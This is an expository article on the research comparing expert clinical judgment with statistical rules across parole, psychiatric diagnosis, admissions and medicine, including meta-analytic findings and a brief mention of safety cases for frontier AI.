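# Clinical versus statistical prediction and the limits of unaided expert judgment

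## What is compared when experts are set against rules

Psychological research on clinical versus statistical prediction compares two ways of forecasting how a case will turn out. Either an expert looks over the facts and forms an opinion, or a fixed rule, such as a points table or an equation, turns the same facts into a prediction. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, for parolees, psychiatric patients, students and many others, and the rules have usually done at least as well as the experts. The subject takes its name from the American psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

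The earliest comparison Meehl found concerned parole in Illinois. Prison psychiatrists gave their opinions on whether a prisoner would keep out of trouble if released early. Ernest Burgess, a sociologist who worked with the state parole board, instead took 21 facts from each man's file, including his age, his type of offense, his earlier record and whether he had held a job. He gave a point for each fact in the man's favor and added up the points. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

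Suppose a psychiatrist and a clerk have the same file on a man of 24 with a burglary conviction, one earlier sentence and a steady job before his arrest. The psychiatrist reads it and considers what sort of person he is. The clerk marks the same facts on Burgess's sheet, arrives at, say, eleven points, and looks up how men with eleven points have behaved. Meehl asked which of the two predicts more accurately, given the same information and a short list of possible outcomes.

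When an expert and a rule disagree, a board has to choose which forecast to follow, so the common suggestion to use both does not settle the decision. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, give the example of an applicant to dental school. The equation predicts that he will do well, but the dean's committee, using the same facts, predicts that he will do poorly. The school cannot both admit and reject him. Such disagreements occur in a sizable share of cases.

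### Collecting facts and combining them

In this literature, clinical judgment means a prediction that someone makes by combining information in their head. The term covers deans and parole officers as well as clinicians. A mechanical rule is any fully specified procedure that always gives the same prediction for the same inputs. A statistical rule is a mechanical rule whose weights or rates come from past outcomes. Older books call it "actuarial", after insurers' tables. The conditions for a tax credit, an example from Recht, are mechanical but not statistical, because fixed thresholds settle who qualifies and nobody derived them from the outcomes of earlier claimants. Burgess's scheme is partly statistical. As Grove and Meehl describe it, expert opinion decided which facts were favorable and every fact counted equally, so the tally alone is only mechanical. The table linking each tally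 to a failure rate is statistical because it comes from past outcomes.

A cue is a piece of information used to make a prediction, such as a test score or a prior conviction. The outcome is what the prediction is about and what someone later observes.

Meehl distinguished the kind of information used in a prediction from the way it is combined. Test scores can be combined by an expert's judgment or by a rule, and so can impressions from interviews, and all four pairings exist. The dispute is about how the information is combined, though people often take it to be about whether test scores are better than interviews and human insight.

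| | Someone combines it in their head | A rule combines it |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | A psychologist interprets a personality profile | An equation weights the scores and adds them |
| Interviews and life history | A clinic team discusses a social worker's case history | A table predicts delinquency from background facts |

A rule can use an expert's impressions as cues. In 1941, Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were highly interpretive, such as whether a patient's character was more "anal" or more "oral" in the Freudian sense. Psychiatrists supplied those ratings, and the scale combined them by addition. A result in favor of rules therefore applies only to the last step, turning the collected information into a forecast. It is not an argument against interviewing people or using trained observers.

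One study in Meehl's book isolates the step of combining information unusually well. The extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describe skilled case readers who rated several fairly complex factors from a client's first interview. A crude formula that combined their ratings correlated 0.52 with the client's later "movement", or progress, in a new set of 47 cases. The same readers also made an overall yes-or-no prediction from the same interviews. Those predictions were unrelated to the outcomes, and the readers did not agree with one another. The readers seem to have been able to identify the relevant factors but not to combine them into a prediction. The sample was small, but both methods used the same readers and interviews, so differences in either can't explain the result.

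### Conditions for a fair test

Meehl confined his question tightly, and the conditions matter for everything that anyone has since claimed on the strength of it.

The expert and the rule must have the same information. If a psychiatrist also interviews a prisoner and then predicts better than a statistical table, we can't tell whether the psychiatrist's reasoning or the interview made the difference. The only exception is when the expert has more information than the rule uses and still predicts no better, because the extra information cannot explain the expert's failure to beat the rule.

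The comparison requires a question with a few possible outcomes that are known beforehand, such as whether a parolee will violate parole or a student will pass the first year. Open-ended questions, like what is troubling a patient, have no list of answers to choose from, and according to Recht, Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for them.

Both sides must also make their predictions before anyone knows the result, and for the same cases. In Wittman's study, the hospital's psychiatric staff made their prognoses before treatment, and a staff meeting afterwards judged how well the patients had done. Grove and Meehl suspect that the earlier opinions influenced the later verdicts and raised the psychiatrists' score. In Burgess's study, the psychiatrists could call a man doubtful, while the points table gave a prediction for everyone. This favoured the psychiatrists, because forecasters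 look more accurate when they can skip the hard cases.

The last condition is that the score covers many cases and counts them all equally. Meehl granted that a clinician may notice something no table contains, such as a broken leg that will keep a regular moviegoer at home. He held that one must count how often such insights are right, just as one counts the table's correct predictions.

Recht argues that this condition all but decides the contest, and the reasoning is short enough to follow with numbers. Take 100 men whose files are identical on every recorded fact, and suppose that 30 of them will break parole. Because the information is the same for all, the forecaster has to give all of them the same probability. Score the forecast by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a violation, 0 for none), averaged over the men, so that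 lower is better. A forecaster who gives every man 0.3 scores 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. One who gives 0.5 scores 0.25, and one who gives 0 scores 0.30. No number beats 0.3, the group's own rate. In general, for a group with data *x*, the best prediction is the *p* that minimizes

*q*ₓ *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) *S*(*p*, 0),

where *q*ₓ is the share of the group in which the outcome occurs and *S* is the penalty for predicting *p* when the result is 1 or 0. Nothing about the individual man enters the expression. Whatever the penalty, the ideal forecaster needs only the rate for each group, and Recht accordingly calls the contest a rigged game.

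The argument is correct, but it settles less than the word "rigged" suggests because it applies to a forecaster who already knows the true rates. A real table only estimates them from earlier cases, and the estimates can be bad if the sample is small, the recorded facts are uninformative, or the people have changed since the table was made. Recht lists these failings too. A good expert could in principle beat a poor table under Meehl's conditions, so researchers had to run the comparisons rather than derive the answer.

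### How to keep score

Suppose that 100 men leave prison on parole and 20 of them break it. The base rate of violation, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, is 20 percent. A psychiatrist had predicted that 20 of the men would break parole and 80 would succeed. Seven of the first group and 13 of the second broke parole, so the psychiatrist correctly predicted 7 failures and 67 successes. That is a hit rate (the share of predictions that prove correct) of 74 percent. Someone who predicted success for every man, without reading any files, would have had a hit rate of 80 percent.

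The psychiatrist still had some ability to tell the men apart, since 35 percent of those he marked as risks broke parole, against 16 percent of the others. Validity, the correlation between predictions and outcomes, measures this ability. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation, and here it is about 0.19, which is weak but real. Predicting success for every man gives a better hit rate but has no validity, because it treats them all alike. Readers of these studies have to check which measure the researchers chose, and whether they give a single hit rate or a separate one for each kind of prediction. The invented psychiatrist is right about 84 percent of the men he expects to succeed and 35 percent of those he expects to fail.

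A rule can look more accurate than it is when it is tested on the same cases used to build it. An analyst who tries many weightings of the 21 facts on these 100 men and keeps the one that fits best might reach a hit rate of 88 percent, but some of that success comes from chance features of this group. The same weights might score 81 percent on the next hundred parolees. That second figure is the one to use in judging the rule, because it comes from cross-validation, which means testing a rule on cases that played no part in building it. The correlation for the case readers' formula also fell, from 0.62 in the cases used to build it to 0.52 in new ones.

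This risk was small for Burgess's points table. Grove and Meehl explain that he drew up the list of facts beforehand, did not try to tune the weights, and had a very large sample. They put it at 3,000 men, 1,000 from each of three prisons, correcting the figure of 1,000 in Meehl's book. In the passages that Pollock reproduces, Meehl concedes that some other early studies tested a rule on the same cases used to set its weights, which overstates the rule's accuracy. But he points out that eight of the studies with several cues used weights assigned by judgment or other rough methods, which puts the rule at a disadvantage.

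### Whether a rate can apply to one person

Many psychologists of the 1940s thought it was a mistake to compare experts with rules at all. Gordon Allport, who studied personality through diaries and other personal documents, argued this in 1942 in a passage that Meehl quoted and Recht reprints. Allport wrote that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of doing so. He thought the delinquent was already certain to offend again or certain not to, and that someone who knew all the causes at work in the delinquent's life could say which.

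The British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, an early advocate of the randomized clinical trial, met the same objection from doctors, that patients are too different from one another to be counted. He replied in 1952 that if this were true, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would be worthless too, because it consists of having seen what happened to other people. A clinician who favors a treatment after watching it work three times is also reasoning from past cases, but from fewer of them and without keeping a tally.

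Meehl stood between the two, nearer to Hill. Allport may well be right that causes fix each outcome in advance, but this doesn't help someone who does not know the causes. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette, with a choice between a revolver that has one cartridge in its six chambers and a revolver that has five. The prisoner will pull the trigger only once, so there is no long run for the odds to describe, yet it is hard to imagine anyone being indifferent between the guns. Once the cylinder stops, the result is fixed, but the prisoner cannot see whether the chamber about to fire is loaded, so the odds remain the best guide. A clinician who could see the causes in a patient's life would predict better than the odds, but whether any clinician can do so has to be tested by counting correct predictions.

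Grove and Meehl acknowledge that one problem remains, which statisticians call the reference class problem. Every person belongs to many groups, and no formula determines which group is the right one to use. A depressed patient may be a man over sixty, a widower and someone with an earlier suicide attempt, and the suicide rate differs from group to group. Clinicians face the same problem, since they too must decide which earlier patients the present one resembles, usually without saying so. A retrospective on Meehl's work, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), found that in fifty years nobody had significantly improved on his defense of applying group rates to individuals.

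Hill's reply depends on having earlier patients to look back on. A new and more capable AI system may have hardly any comparable predecessors, yet someone still has to decide whether to release it. One proposed basis for the decision is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, work out how it might apply to the most capable general-purpose AI. The developer sets out the safety objectives, argues that the system meets them, attaches the evidence and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds. Assessors inside or outside the company then review the document, and a board or a regulator decides. One sample objective is that the system should have less than a one in ten million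 chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Records of past systems can't establish such a rate, so people have to use judgment. In the same sketch, developers consult experts to decide which dangerous capabilities a system must not have, and a reviewer may have to accept or reject a loose claim, such as that the safeguards are sufficient. Buhl and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. The assessor has to decide only whether the system is safe enough, which meets Meehl's requirement for a short list of answers, but there is no long record of scored cases to base the decision on.

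## Comparisons in psychiatry, parole, admissions and medicine

Parole boards, hospitals and colleges have long records of how earlier cases ended, and the best-known comparisons of experts with rules come from these institutions. In some, the rule was much more accurate, and in others the two tied or an expert was slightly more accurate.

### Parole

The 21 facts in Burgess's parole tally, each scored 0 or 1, included the nationality of a man's father and the county that had indicted him. The passages of Meehl's book that Pollock reproduces set the tally against two prison psychiatrists and give a separate hit rate for each kind of prediction. (A later account by Meehl and a co-author mentions a third psychiatrist.)

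| | Share of predicted successes who succeeded | Share of predicted failures who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Burgess's tally | 76% | 69% |
| One psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| The other psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

Both psychiatrists did a little better than the tally when they predicted success. But they could also call a man doubtful, which could have raised their hit rates, and nobody knows how many men they put in that category. In an invented example, 25 of 100 men break parole. A psychiatrist expects 60 of the 100 to succeed, and nine of those fail, so his hit rate is 85 percent. He calls another 20 doubtful, and ten of those fail. If the board made him predict success for the doubtful men too, 19 of his 80 predicted successes would fail, and his hit rate would drop to 76 percent, the same as the tally's.

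The predicted failures are harder to explain away. Of every 100 men the first psychiatrist predicted would fail, 70 completed parole, compared with 31 of every 100 the tally predicted would fail. In Minnesota in the same decade, 21.8 percent of parolees broke parole. If the Illinois rate was similar, the men this psychiatrist predicted would fail did so only slightly more often than the average parolee. The second psychiatrist did much better but was still well behind the tally.

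Accounts differ on how Burgess's points were set. Grove and Meehl write that expert opinion settled which facts were favorable, but criminologists who took up the method say a category of men earned a point if its members had broken parole less often than average. If so, Burgess tested the points on the same men whose outcomes had helped to set them, which would make the tally look more accurate than it was. The effect was probably small, because he had thousands of cases and only a yes-or-no choice for each category.

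The Minnesota figure comes from Vold's *Prediction Methods and Parole* (1931), which repeated Burgess's method with a safeguard against this problem. Vold divided the records of 1,192 men paroled from the state's prison and reformatory between 1922 and 1927 into an "operating" group of 597 and a control group of 595. He tabulated violation rates for each group, so that a reader could check whether a score associated with a high rate in one was also associated with a high rate in the other. Vold also went through files a second time to see whether the same person would record the same facts again, since a points table's consistency is worth little if a man is coded as a heavy drinker one time and a moderate one the next. He reported the results for habits and character traits separately from the rest.

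Vold did not set out to judge the parole board, whose practice he attributed to common sense. Judging it fairly from its decisions alone would have been hard. *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making*, a study of the Pennsylvania board, points out that release decisions rest partly on evaluations of what a prisoner has done and partly on predictions of what he will do. A board that keeps a low-risk man in prison has not necessarily predicted wrongly, because it may think he deserves more time. Burgess avoided this difficulty by using the psychiatrists' forecasts.

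### Psychiatry

Lewis Goldberg's 1965 study of psychiatric diagnosis was much larger than most of the others, and clinicians expected to do well at the task. It used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false questionnaire that yields a profile of scores on separate scales. Clinicians used the profile to help distinguish psychotic patients, who have lost touch with reality, from those then called neurotic, who had milder disorders such as chronic anxiety.

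Meehl had chosen this problem because clinicians held that a profile has to be read as a whole, since the meaning of a high score on one scale depends on the scores on the others. If they were right, a formula that just added up scales should do badly. Meehl collected the profiles of 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all with a clear diagnosis of one kind or the other, and recruited 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience. Each psychologist rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, with no other information about the patients.

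The rule was a sum of five scales:

*L* + *Pa* + *Sc* − *Hy* − *Pt*

*L* is the "lie" scale, which detects people who present themselves as implausibly virtuous. *Pa* stands for paranoia, *Sc* for schizophrenia, *Hy* for hysteria and *Pt* for psychasthenia, an old name for obsessive worry. The formula adds the first three scores and subtracts the last two. A total of 45 or more indicated psychosis, and a lower total indicated neurosis. An invented patient who scores 50 on *L*, 70 on *Pa*, 75 on *Sc*, 62 on *Hy* and 68 on *Pt* gets 195 − 130 = 65 and is classified as psychotic. Another, with scores of 46, 58, 62, 74 and 76, gets 166 − 150 = 16 and is classified as neurotic. The average person in the general population scores about 50 on each scale, for a total of 50, so the formula would classify that person as psychotic too. It is therefore useful only for sorting patients who are already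 known to have one condition or the other.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed the same data and reported the validities for each hospital, using the patients' recorded diagnoses as the outcome.

| Sample | Patients | Formula | Average clinician | Best clinician in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| B | 77 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| C | 103 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
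| D | 42 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| E | 181 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| F | 166 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| G | 200 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| All | 861 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Across all the patients, the formula did better than each of the 29 clinicians. Its validity was 0.44, compared with 0.35 for the clinicians' averaged ratings. The hit rates were about 70 percent for the formula, 62 percent for the average clinician and 67 percent for the best clinician. The formula was a sum of five scales. Using all 11, with the weights that best fitted these same patients, would have raised its validity only to 0.46.

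The average clinician beat the formula in sample A, and the best clinician beat it in samples A, C and E. But a hospital could not have made much use of this, because it would have had to know in advance which clinician to ask, and the most accurate clinician in one sample was not the most accurate in the next.

Sample A may also have been contaminated. Goldberg marks only B, D and E as "uncontaminated", which in this literature normally means that the people who recorded the outcome had not seen the material used to predict it. If the doctors who diagnosed the patients in sample A had seen the MMPI profiles, their diagnoses would reflect the usual clinical reading of a profile, and psychologists who read profiles the same way would get credit for agreeing with them. The formula beat the average clinician in all three uncontaminated samples, though in sample E only by 0.27 to 0.20.

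Grove and Meehl note that Goldberg tried an extremely large number of mechanical schemes, and the best of so many will usually owe some of its lead to luck. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.16 across 861 patients. A more basic limitation is that the "right answer" was itself a clinical diagnosis. The study measured how well a formula and 29 psychologists could reproduce other clinicians' conclusions from a questionnaire, not how well they could predict what would happen to the patients.

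In Wittman's study of electroshock therapy, which did follow patients to a later result, a 30-item scale beat the psychiatric staff by a far wider margin. The scale placed 90 percent of the patients who went into remission in the right category, and the staff placed 52 percent. Among patients who did not improve, the figures were 85 and 49 percent. Both did worst with patients who improved slightly, at 46 and 34 percent. Over all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81 percent of the time and the staff about 45 percent. Grove and Meehl took these figures from a graph, so they are approximate, but the gap is too large for reading errors to explain. The scale's weights weren't tuned to the sample. They came from a judgment of how much importance each item had been given in earlier studies. Still, the gap is so much larger than in the other studies here that the result deserves some caution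 until someone repeats it.

### Admissions

Colleges were convenient for these comparisons because every student gets grades within months. Theodore Sarbin studied 162 students who entered the arts college of the University of Minnesota in the fall of 1939. A clerk predicted each student's first-quarter grades by putting the student's high school rank and college aptitude test score into an equation, with weights derived from an earlier group of students. Five counselors at the university, four of them with doctorates, predicted the same grades on an eight-point scale.

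Besides the clerk's two numbers, the counselors had a preliminary interviewer's notes, the results of further aptitude and achievement tests, a vocational interest test, a personality inventory, and an eight-page form covering topics such as hobbies, siblings, magazines in the home and whether the student had a quiet place to study. Then they interviewed the student. Their predictions correlated 0.69 with the women's grades and 0.35 with the men's, compared with 0.70 and 0.45 for the equation.

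For the women, then, the two methods tied. Meehl gave conflicting accounts of the result for the men. In 1954 he found no significant difference between the methods, but he and Grove later called the difference significant. The earlier reading looks safer, because there were only 73 men and a gap between 0.35 and 0.45 could easily arise by chance in a group of that size. Even a tie reflects poorly on the counselors, since they had interviewed every student and read several times as much about each one as the clerk had.

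Two other studies in Meehl's book have much the same design. In 1936 Henry Chauncey, later president of the Educational Testing Service, compared an equation with three members of the freshman dean's office at Harvard, who also read letters of recommendation and the students' reasons for applying. All four validities for the 100 freshmen were in the 0.60s. One of the three staff members had the highest validity and the equation had the second highest, but the difference was too small to mean anything. Melton's study had 543 freshmen and 14 counselors, all graduate students in psychology or educational psychology. The counselors interviewed each student for 45 minutes to an hour and knew both of the numbers used in the equation. They tended to overestimate the students' grades, and their average error was larger than the equation's. Eleven of the 14 were less accurate than the equation. The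 other three were more accurate, but not significantly.

A graduate school has a harder problem, since most of its applicants have already done well and the school cares about more than their grades. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes his earlier study of 111 students whom the University of Oregon's psychology department admitted between 1964 and 1967. In the spring of 1969, the faculty rated them from 5 (outstanding) to 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty). Dawes compared two predictors of these ratings. The first was the average rating that the admissions committee had given each applicant. The second was a regression equation with three cues: Graduate Record Examination score, undergraduate grade average, and a measure of how selective the student's college was.

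The equation had a cross-validated correlation of 0.38 with the faculty ratings, compared with 0.19 for the committee. Giving the three cues equal weight did better still. Writers on the subject often quote the 0.38 and 0.19, but according to a footnote in Dawes's article, the committee's figure covers only 23 of the 111 students because the committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year. With 23 people, an observed correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to nearly 0.6. We therefore can't tell from the Oregon comparison alone whether the committee was useless or better than the equation.

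The study may also understate the committee's accuracy, because the department had turned away the applicants the committee rated lowest. Every student in the study therefore had a fairly good rating, and ratings that differ so little are unlikely to correlate strongly with anything. The same selection narrows the spread of test scores and grades, though probably by less, because the committee did not choose on those alone. A proper test of an admissions committee would require admitting some of the applicants it rejected and seeing how they did.

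In 1979 the University of Texas Medical School at Houston interviewed and ranked about 800 applicants and filled its 150 places from the upper part of the list. The state legislature then required it to take 50 more students. By then the better-ranked applicants had gone elsewhere, so the school had to take applicants from near the bottom of its list, most of whom no other medical school had accepted. Richard DeVaul and colleagues compared the two groups in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1987. They found no meaningful difference in dropout rates, in academic and clinical performance at the school, or in performance during the first year of training afterward.

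The Texas episode tests the committee's ranking of applicants whose records were already respectable enough to earn an interview. It does not show that anyone can succeed in medical school, or that an equation would have chosen better, since no statistical rule was involved. Differences in grades and background accounted for only a minor part of the gap in ranking between the two groups. Most of the rest came from interview impressions, which had no visible bearing on how the students turned out. With only 50 students in the second group, a modest difference in outcomes could have escaped notice, but by ranking applicants hundreds of places apart, the committee implied a larger one.

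### Medicine

Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, is a clear medical example of experts identifying useful information but failing to combine it well. According to Dawes, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, coded features of each tissue sample, and rated the overall severity of the disease. All of the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had lived. The correlations were all close to zero, and for some doctors, the patients rated as more severely ill lived slightly longer. But when Einhorn entered the coded features into a regression equation, they did predict survival.

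The equation therefore depended on the doctors, because a clerk could not have coded the biopsies. Meehl's book had described the same pattern with far fewer cases. The ratings made by its case readers predicted clients' progress when a formula combined them. Einhorn's doctors were rating severity, and nobody had asked them to estimate survival in months, which may explain part of the failure. But a severity rating for a fatal disease is not much use to the patient or the next doctor if it is unrelated to how soon the patient dies.

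Acute abdominal pain is a different sort of problem, because the surgeon finds out within hours or days whether the diagnosis was right. In Leeds in the early 1970s, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues built a computer program that chose among seven possible causes, among them appendicitis, a perforated ulcer and pain with no specific cause. It worked by Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For each disease *D* and findings *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, the program calculated

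*P*(*D*) × *P*(*f*₁ | *D*) × *P*(*f*₂ | *D*) × …

where *P*(*D*) is the share of earlier patients who had the disease, and *P*(*f*₁ | *D*) is the share of patients with that disease who showed the first finding. It then scaled the results so that they added up to 1.

An example with two diseases and invented rates shows the arithmetic. Suppose that 30 percent of patients have appendicitis and 70 percent have nonspecific pain. The pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen in 70 percent of the appendicitis cases and 20 percent of the others. For a patient with this sign, the products are 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 and 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14, so the probability of appendicitis rises from 30 percent to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.14), or 60 percent. If the patient also has a kind of tenderness found in 80 percent of appendicitis cases and 30 percent of the others, the products become 0.168 and 0.042, and the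 probability rises to 80 percent. A doctor reasons roughly this way, but without a record of how common each sign is in each disease. Multiplying the rates assumes that the signs are unrelated among patients with the same disease, which is seldom exactly true.

De Dombal and colleagues tested the program on 304 patients as they came into the hospital and reported the results in the *British Medical Journal* in 1972. The program's diagnosis was right in 91.8 percent of cases, compared with 79.6 percent for the most senior doctor to see each patient. The doctors had examined the patients in person, while the program had only the findings people entered into it. But its rates came from the hospital's own region, so a hospital with a different mix of patients might not get the same result.

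The results were much closer for chest pain. Emergency room doctors have to decide whether a patient may be having a heart attack and needs a bed in the coronary care unit. Lee Goldman and colleagues used the records of 482 patients at one hospital to build a flow chart of questions about a few facts, such as the electrocardiogram and the nature of the pain. They tested it on 468 patients at a second hospital and reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1982 that it did as well as the physicians but no better.

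A larger trial in 1988 tested a revised protocol on 4,770 patients at six hospitals. The protocol detected 88.0 percent of the heart attacks, and the physicians detected 87.8 percent. Among patients who were not having a heart attack, the protocol correctly ruled one out in 74 percent and the physicians in 71 percent. The three-point difference was statistically significant, and using the protocol would have prevented about one in nine unnecessary admissions to the coronary care units. But the comparison is slightly unfair to the physicians, because Goldman's team scored them on whom they admitted, and a doctor may admit a patient who is probably not having a heart attack just to be safe.

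The medical studies don't support a general claim about how much less accurate doctors are than rules. Einhorn's doctors had no measurable success with their overall ratings, the Leeds doctors were right four times in five, and Goldman's physicians nearly matched a protocol built from the records of well over a thousand patients. These results might differ because emergency physicians learn fairly soon whether a patient had a heart attack, while a pathologist who grades a biopsy may never hear how long the patient lived. But three studies with different tasks and measures are too few to establish this.

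### Weak predictions and early outcomes

Most of the winning rules were not very accurate. A correlation is hard to picture, but it can be turned into something more familiar. If predictions and outcomes both follow a bell curve and have correlation *r*, then a person whom the forecast places in the top half will end up there with probability

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

For the men in Sarbin's study, this gives 65 percent for the equation and 61 percent for the counselors. In the Oregon study, it gives 62 percent for the equation and 56 percent for the committee. Guessing would give 50 percent. People using either method would have found it hard to tell from daily experience which was better, and both would have seemed to fail often.

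Dawes observed that psychologists tend to take the rule's low correlation as a sign that equations are a poor method, but the experts' still lower correlation as a sign that the researcher picked the wrong experts. The complaint about the choice of experts has some force against an individual study. Meehl admitted that readers knew too little about the skill of the clinicians in the early studies, one of whom was a Bavarian physician he knew nothing more about. Only five of those studies scored the clinicians separately. Where researchers did so, a few experts usually matched the rule or did slightly better, as one Harvard dean and three of Melton's counselors did. This could be chance, since someone would come first even if everyone were guessing. Meehl wanted studies that followed the same clinicians over time to find out whether the good ones stayed good. Among the studies here, Goldberg's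 seven samples come closest to this, and the most accurate judge kept changing from sample to sample.

The outcomes were also mostly short-term. Sarbin's counselors predicted grades after one quarter, and Melton's and Chauncey's predicted first-year grades. Parole studies generally counted violations during parole, although Vold also traced which men had acquired new criminal records four to six years after discharge. Researchers chose these outcomes because they could get the data. High school rank is an obvious predictor of college grades because it is itself based on grades. Dawes conceded that a graduate school would rather predict something like a fulfilled professional life, which nobody can measure until at least 20 years after the student has left. None of these studies followed students long enough to show whether admissions committees predict that better or worse than they predict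 grades.

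## What pooled reviews found, and whether the contest was fair

People can cite a single study to argue against rules, such as Goldman's on chest-pain patients, or for them, such as Wittman's on an electroshock scale. A meta-analysis makes it harder to pick only favorable studies, because it gathers every study on a question that meets stated conditions and converts their results to a common measure. The largest one comparing experts with rules is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000).

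### How Grove's team chose and scored the studies

The team looked for English-language studies published since the 1920s that predicted something about health or human behavior and gave results for at least one human judge and one mechanical rule. They found 136 studies, containing 617 separate comparisons. Grove and Meehl, who described the project before the full report came out, list bankruptcy, parole violation and success in training or employment among the outcomes. The judges ranged from people with no experience to medical subspecialists, and the rules ranged from a cutoff on a single test score to early artificial intelligence programs.

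The team included a comparison only if both methods made predictions for the same people. They left it out if clinicians could decline to judge the hard cases and the rule could not. If a clinician's "maybe" clearly meant a middling probability, they kept the comparison, coded the answers 1, 2 and 3, and correlated the codes with the outcomes. Clinicians also had to have the same information as the rule or more, and in most of the studies they had more.

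Ties are probably somewhat more common in the literature than in the review. The team dropped studies that reported only that the two methods "did not differ significantly", because these gave no accuracies, and most of them would have been near ties.

To compare hit rates with correlations, the team converted each hit rate *p* to arcsin √*p* and each correlation *r* to ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]. The effect size is the rule's transformed accuracy minus the clinician's, so a positive number favors the rule. When a study had several comparisons, its score was the median effect size. For the men among Sarbin's students, the rule's correlation was 0.45 and the clinician's was 0.35, which gives an effect size of 0.12. For the women, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.69, which gives 0.02. The study's score is the median of the two, 0.07.

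The team counted a study as a clear win for one side if its score favored that side by at least 0.1, a threshold that Grove and Meehl call somewhat arbitrary. On those two comparisons, Sarbin's study is a near tie. A score of 0.1 corresponds to hit rates of 50 and 60 percent, or correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. When both methods are very accurate, a smaller gap is enough, such as 80 against 88 percent or 90 against 96. For the middling hit rates common in this field, the threshold is nine or ten percentage points. Recht gives it as five, which is close only for hit rates around 90 percent.

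The choice of measure can also determine whether a study counts as a tie or a win. Goldberg's formula had a hit rate of 70 percent and his average clinician 62 percent, which gives an effect size of 0.08, a near tie. The correlations for the same patients were 0.44 and 0.28, which gives an effect size of 0.18, a clear win for the formula.

### What the 136 studies showed

Rules clearly won in 63 studies, clinicians clearly won in eight, and the other 65 were near ties. (Grove and Meehl's earlier count was 64, eight and 64.) If neither method were better and the studies were independent, the chance of rules winning at least 63 of the 71 clear results would be far below one in a billion.

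The size of the rules' advantage is less certain than its direction. Grove and colleagues put the average advantage at about 10 percent. Depending on the analysis, rules were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 percent. Rules won about twice as often as they lost if the figures least favorable to them are combined, and about eight times as often if the most favorable are.

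*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes the advantage as small but consistent (*d* = 0.12). That number fits Grove's own units much better than standard deviations, the usual units for *d* in psychology. A difference of 0.12 standard deviations is hardly noticeable, but in Grove's units 0.12 is the difference between hit rates of 70 and 80 percent, which matches the 10 percent in the team's summary. With that advantage, a parole board with a thousand cases a year would make a hundred more correct forecasts.

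Grove's team had hoped to find areas in which clinicians do better, but the eight studies that clinicians won came from different fields and involved different kinds of clinician, with no obvious feature in common. In seven of the eight, the clinicians had more information than the rule. This may partly explain their success, but it is weak evidence because clinicians had extra information in most of the other studies too. If six in ten of all the studies gave clinicians more information, a random set of eight would include at least seven such studies about one time in ten. Grove and Meehl attributed the eight results to a combination of sampling error and the extra information.

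Training and experience made little difference to how well clinicians did against the rule. Extra information didn't generally close the gap either, and clinicians did relatively worse when the material included a clinical interview. The studies differed in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that interviews mislead people. But it is evidence against the common belief that experts have an advantage because they meet the person, and it fits the Texas medical school's experience with interviews.

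The kind of rule mattered somewhat. Weighted sums, such as regression equations, did best, and adding up raw scores did less well. Without Goldberg's study, rules that let one fact change the meaning of another had a hit rate only about two percentage points higher than simpler rules. Almost all of their apparent advantage came from that study, which counted heavily because Goldberg tried so many formulas.

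### Mental health and hiring

In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 56 years of studies of mental health practitioners, comparing them only with statistical rules. In their strictest sample of 48 comparisons, the rules were 13 percent more accurate. According to Recht, 52 percent of the 48 favored the rule, 38 percent were about even and 10 percent favored the clinician. These proportions are reassuringly close to Grove's, but the two reviews are not fully independent because the teams searched many of the same decades.

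Hiring gives experts a better chance to succeed, because they often know the job and the organization well and may have watched the candidates for a day or more. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. Many of the experts were staff at assessment centers, where candidates take tests and work through simulated tasks under observation. With one partial exception, the experts had at least as much information as the rule used.

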